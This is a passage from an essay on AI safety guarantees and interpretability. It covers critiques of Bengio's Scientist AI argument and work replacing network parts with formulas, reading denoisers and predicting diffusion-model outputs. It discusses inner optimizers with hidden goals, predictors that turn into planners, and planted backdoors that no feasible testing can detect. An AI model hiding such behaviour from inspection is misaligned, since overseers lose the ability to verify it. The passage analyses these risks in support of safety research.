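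They respond that such an optimizer would either show up in the explanations or have to keep up a coordinated pattern of errors, which the theorem is supposed to make unlikely. The second possibility brings the argument back to R_shell and C_bad. Shared causes also matter most here, because an inner optimizer with a goal would be a single feature that coordinates many errors. So we can't work out how rare such optimizers are among low-loss networks by multiplying the probabilities of separate errors.

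A simpler argument in the paper avoids C_bad. If the Predictor approaches the posterior as computing power grows, and the guardrail would be adequate with a perfect posterior, the system becomes safe in the limit. But this doesn't cover the imperfect Predictors that training produces before reaching that limit, which are the only ones anybody could use.

### What critics dispute

In April 2026, before the paper came out, Bengio told interviewer Wiblin that his conditions gave a "vanishingly small probability" of the AI doing something bad of its own accord. He said people would be able to examine the conditions and decide "whether they buy the math". The main theorem's mathematics is easy to accept, so most of the disagreement should be about the conditions.

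*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* raises this problem for an earlier guardrail bound from the same research programme. That bound assumes that the system has an adequate model of the world. The essay argues that nobody can enforce this condition without already having what the guarantee was supposed to provide, and that the programme's case against goal-directedness follows the same pattern. A similar objection could apply to C_bad, because anyone who could show that it is small would already know a great deal about which networks training produces.

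This objection counts more against calling the theorem a guarantee than against using it to decide what to measure. Bengio and colleagues propose checking, among Predictors with nearly the same loss, whether gradients and other quantities that influence training also predict a proxy for danger. If they do, training could be increasing the share of Predictors that are dangerous.

Another critic, in *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, expects a successful Scientist AI to have the same alignment failures as agentic AI. A related worry is that the best predictor may be a planner, because planning works across so many problems. One reply is that this worry assumes an existing planner that is told to predict, whereas training fits a network to past observations. The reply is convincing for a denoiser, because its training would never reward a plan to influence anybody. It is less convincing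 for a Predictor that has to forecast what planners do. Such a Predictor may need planning machinery to forecast well, even if the loss never rewards using that machinery to influence events.

A network that isn't goal-directed can still end up being used to choose actions. If someone trains a network only to grade chess moves, and a program then plays whichever move gets the highest grade, the combined system plays to win. Consequence-invariant training doesn't prevent this, because the program turns the grades into moves after training.

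## Whether inspection could exclude unintended computation

Arguments about training concern what networks are likely to learn, but engineers can also examine a particular network once it exists. A fixed structure makes this easier. The code determines exactly which numbers enter and leave each learned part, so engineers can record them while the system runs.

Recording intermediate values also shrinks the search for an explanation. Suppose a graph network predicts how particles accelerate, and its message and update functions each have 1,000 candidate formulas. Someone who can record only positions and accelerations has to test a million combinations, but recording the messages too lets them fit the two functions separately, in 2,000 tests. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) use this argument in *SymTorch* to explain why graph networks suit their software, which turns parts of trained networks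 into formulas.

### Putting a formula in place of the network

Their method has four steps:

1. Run the trained system on sample data and record what enters and leaves the learned part.
2. Search for formulas that produce the same outputs from the same inputs. The program randomly alters and recombines the better formulas and keeps the most accurate one of each length.
3. Choose a formula that balances accuracy against length, and put it where the network was.
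4. Measure the whole system again. If it has become worse, retrain the remaining parts around the formula.

They applied the search to graph networks like those of Cranmer and colleagues, whose messages sometimes matched physical forces. One message function had roughly 200,000 weights. For one component of its messages, a constant gave an error of 0.0888, a formula with 16 symbols gave 0.0260, and one with 18 symbols gave 0.0128. Adding two more symbols lowered the error only to 0.0125, so the program selected the 18-symbol formula. This formula had the form of the correct law, in which the force falls with the square of the distance.

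The researchers tested two message components in each of four physical systems. When messages had as many components as the space has dimensions, the search found the right form all eight times, and it did equally well when training gradually removed the surplus components. With 100 components it succeeded four times, although those networks predicted accelerations about as well. A failed search therefore doesn't show that a network is doing something wrong.

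Some formulas also lacked the mass of the particle receiving the message. The network had apparently learned to send accelerations instead of forces, which gives the same predictions and leaves the update function less to compute. The formula makes it easy to see that this departure from the intended role is harmless.

Tan, Soubki and Cranmer tested how replacing a network with formulas affects a whole system, using the Lorenz equations, which describe three quantities that change chaotically. They mixed the three quantities into ten measurements. A linear layer reduced these to three numbers, a small network predicted how fast those numbers were changing, and a second linear map converted the result back. On a later stretch of the trajectory used for training, the network's squared error was 8.2. With formulas in place of the network, the error was 15.7, or 12.7 after retraining the linear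 layer. All three errors are below 0.2% of the variance. But on 200 new trajectories, both versions with formulas had much lower errors than the network. The researchers suggest that the network had learned piecemeal rules that suited only the trajectory it was trained on.

If a system works as well with the formula as with the learned part, engineers can deploy it with the formula instead. Removing the network also removes any unintended computation inside it, and anyone can work out what an 18-symbol formula does on an untested input. The other learned parts still need examining, especially if they were retrained, because computation can shift between parts, as it did in the dog-counting experiment. A part that is only a single linear layer can take on little of this computation.

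### Reading a denoiser one image at a time

Nobody has a short formula that matches a good denoiser for photographs, but researchers can describe what such a network does to a particular picture. Most denoisers add constants, called biases, in every layer. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, removed them. What remains is multiplication by weights and a rule that sets negative values to zero. For a given noisy image y, one can note which values the rule sets to zero, and the whole network then reduces to a single matrix:

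D(y) = A_y y

Each row of A_y lists how much every noisy pixel contributes to one pixel of the output. For an image of 40 × 40 pixels, A_y has 1,600 rows, and an engineer can display each one as a picture.

The rows that Mohan and colleagues display are weighted averages. Each average covers a wide area in flat regions, stays mostly on one side of an edge when near one, and widens as the noise increases. The matrix also discards most of the input, preserving a small number of patterns that together contain almost all of the clean image. A denoiser should behave this way, and checking that it does is a much more detailed test than comparing its output with the clean image.

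Removing the biases also restricts what the network can compute, because doubling the brightness of the input must then exactly double the output. In the two-pixel scanner, the offset h would have to grow in proportion to the sum of the pixels, which excludes the rule that gave 2 for even sums and 0 for odd ones. With more pixels, the output can still depend on their relative brightness in complicated ways. The 2019 networks performed as well as their ordinary counterparts at the noise levels used in training, and far better at other noise levels. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) applies the same design to a more modern network.

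*Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local interpretations, which concern a single input, from global ones. The matrix A_y is a local interpretation, and Mohan and colleagues warn that a small change to the image can produce a different matrix.

For example, let s be the brightness of a spot and c the brightness of a pixel in the corner, and suppose that a bias-free network gives the spot the new value

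max(0, s − max(0, c − s))

If the corner's brightness c is less than the spot's brightness s, the spot keeps its brightness. If c is more than 2s, the spot disappears. In both cases the spot's row gives the corner a weight of zero, because a slight change to the corner makes no difference. The row shows the dependence only when c is between s and 2s. An engineer who looked at pictures with dark corners would find nothing unusual. In a picture with a very bright corner, the engineer could see that the network had deleted the spot but couldn't tell why from the row.

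### Extra patterns that the task does not need

A local reading is most useful when the right answer is known. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) provides such a case, using pictures of disks that varied in only five ways: the disk's horizontal position, vertical position, size and brightness, and the brightness of the background. When there is little noise, an ideal denoiser preserves five patterns, one for each kind of variation, and removes everything else.

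The trained network preserved those five patterns, but it also preserved ripples along the edge of the disk and across the background. These ripples let some noise through, and their number grew as the noise level fell. Similar ripples that follow the contours seem to help on photographs of faces, so the network apparently tends to use them in general, even where they are useless. Inspection found this unintended computation, and its only known effect is a slightly noisier picture. Extra patterns would be much harder to identify for faces, because nobody can list the patterns that an ideal denoiser would preserve there.

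Kadkhodaie and colleagues also trained two denoisers on separate sets of 100,000 faces and used each in a loop that generates images from noise. Starting from the same noise, the two produced nearly identical new faces. With 100 training images or fewer, each reproduced pictures from its own set. The agreement between the networks trained on 100,000 faces makes it unlikely that either depends much on peculiarities of its own training pictures. But comparing them can't reveal a tendency they share, such as the ripples. According to *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025), transformers do not appear to have this tendency, so a finding about one architecture may not hold for another.

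### Predicting the output without reading the weights

A denoiser that minimised its training error perfectly would make an image-generating loop reproduce its training pictures. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, asked what the best denoiser would be if it had to work within two limits typical of convolutional networks. Each output pixel can depend only on a patch of the input around it, and the same rule applies everywhere in the image. The answer is a formula that needs no training:

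1. Take the patch around a pixel in the current noisy image.
2. Compare it with every patch of that size in the training pictures.
3. Average the centre pixels of those training patches, giving closer matches more weight, and move the pixel towards the average.

Kamb and Ganguli measured the patch size for each stage of the loop from trained networks and adjusted the formula for the edges of the image. They then started the formula and a network from the same noise and compared the resulting pictures using r², the share of the variation in the network's picture that the formula accounts for. For one type of convolutional network, the median r² was between 0.90 and 0.96 on four collections of small images. Their abstract gives 0.95 for CIFAR-10, while the main text gives 0.90. The median was lower, at 0.77, for a network with attention layers, which can relate distant parts of an image.

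The formula also explains a familiar fault, pictures of trousers with three legs. Late in the loop, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so each part of the picture develops without information about how many legs are elsewhere. Inspection traced this unintended result to a cause unrelated to any goal.

Later work found the prediction less reliable. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, tested it on a different convolutional network, along with their own formula, which derives the relevant pixels from correlations in the training pictures. They also trained a second network with the same design and data but different random starting weights. The average r² was:

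| Images | Kamb and Ganguli's formula | Lukoianov and colleagues' formula | Second trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Faces | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.97 |

The last column gives a useful benchmark for the formulas. A second network built and trained in the same way doesn't match the first exactly, and a formula based only on the design and the data can't predict differences that come from the starting weights. But on photographs and digits, both formulas match the first network much less closely than the second network does, so the networks have something in common that the formulas don't capture.

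Lukoianov and colleagues also changed which pixels a denoiser uses by adding a faint letter W, in a random colour, to every training picture. A map of which inputs affected the output showed that the trained denoiser used pixels arranged in a W, some of them far from the pixel it was restoring. A formula limited to square patches could not represent this shape.

Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, argue that neither small patches nor the statistics of the data are enough to explain what diffusion models produce. They trained variants of one network on the same 1,000 faces. The usual version, which shrinks the image three times internally, generated fairly realistic new faces. A version that shrinks it four times mostly copied training pictures, and one that shrinks it twice produced distorted faces. Anyone relying on a formula would therefore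 have to test it on the exact network in use.

### What a good fit can miss

Even an r² of 0.95 leaves 5% of the variation unexplained, and an error smaller than that can be medically important. If a denoiser erases a 10 × 10 pixel spot from a 256 × 256 pixel image, and the spot differs from its surroundings by three times the image's standard deviation, the erasure accounts for only about 1.4% of the image's variance.

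Rare behaviour is harder still to find, because it barely changes averages and medians. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer fitted their message formulas to 5,000 examples. If a network behaved strangely on one input in 100,000, there would be a 95% chance that none of those examples showed it. A tester would need about three million random inputs for a 95% chance of catching a one-in-a-million behaviour. Engineers who suspect a particular trigger can test for it with far fewer inputs, but unintended computation may have a trigger that nobody thought of.

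A formula that matches a network at one input can fail even on similar inputs. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer also fitted formulas to networks' behaviour around single data points. In one case, on a standard income dataset, the formula's probabilities nearly matched the network's at the chosen point. Across similar inputs, with closer ones weighted more heavily, its decision matched the network's only 32% of the time.

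Testing also has a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a network can plant behaviour in it that no feasible testing will find. Their result concerns deliberate planting and is not evidence that ordinary training produces behaviour hidden this way.

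These problems matter most when the network stays in use and the formula only describes it. Replacing the network with the formula also removes the behavior that the formula doesn't explain. A short formula fitted to 5,000 ordinary examples is very unlikely to reproduce a strange response to one input in 100,000. It is also very unlikely to reproduce useful responses to rare inputs, so a hospital that replaced its denoiser with a formula would have to check that the formula still worked for patients with unusual anatomy.

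### From particles to language models

A learned part is much harder to replace with formulas when it has many inputs and outputs. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer tried this on a language model with 1.5 billion weights and 28 layers, each containing a block that processes one word position at a time. Each block handled too many numbers for the formula search, so they compressed its input to 32 numbers and its output to eight, then fitted eight formulas.

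They started with the blocks whose replacement did the least damage. Replacing one block raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, by 0.44. Replacing four raised it by up to 3 points. In a control experiment, they kept the original blocks but applied the same compression, and perplexity rose nearly as much in most settings. Most of the damage therefore came from information that the compression discarded and the formulas don't describe. They left the attention layers and most of the blocks unchanged.

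One can instead treat the whole model as a single part and fit a formula to its answers. For the product of two three-digit numbers, x₀ and x₁, this gave

x₁(x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀))

The model is unlikely to compute a sine when it multiplies. The extra term probably just helps to fit some of the model's wrong answers. The correct formula, x₀x₁, was also among the candidates, but the selection rule ranked the longer one higher. Wetzel and colleagues would call such a formula a functional interpretation, which relates inputs to outputs but doesn't explain the mechanism inside the model.

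| Learned part | What enters and leaves | Cost | What inspection has covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small message function | A few numbers for each pair of particles | About ten minutes of formula search on a personal computer | The main law behind each message component, when messages are narrow |
| Image denoiser | Thousands of pixels or more | A large matrix for every image, or a comparison with all training patches | One image at a time, or a varying share of the output of small models |
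| Language-model proposal | Text | A separate search for each block, after compression | A few blocks, with some loss of accuracy |

A language model that proposes explanations, like Scientist AI's Explainer, is in the last row. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 words, so tests can cover only a tiny fraction of its inputs or outputs. Designers can restrict the outputs, for example to a fixed list of pump faults, but the input descriptions can still vary almost without limit. A rare phrase in one of them could change which fault the model proposes.
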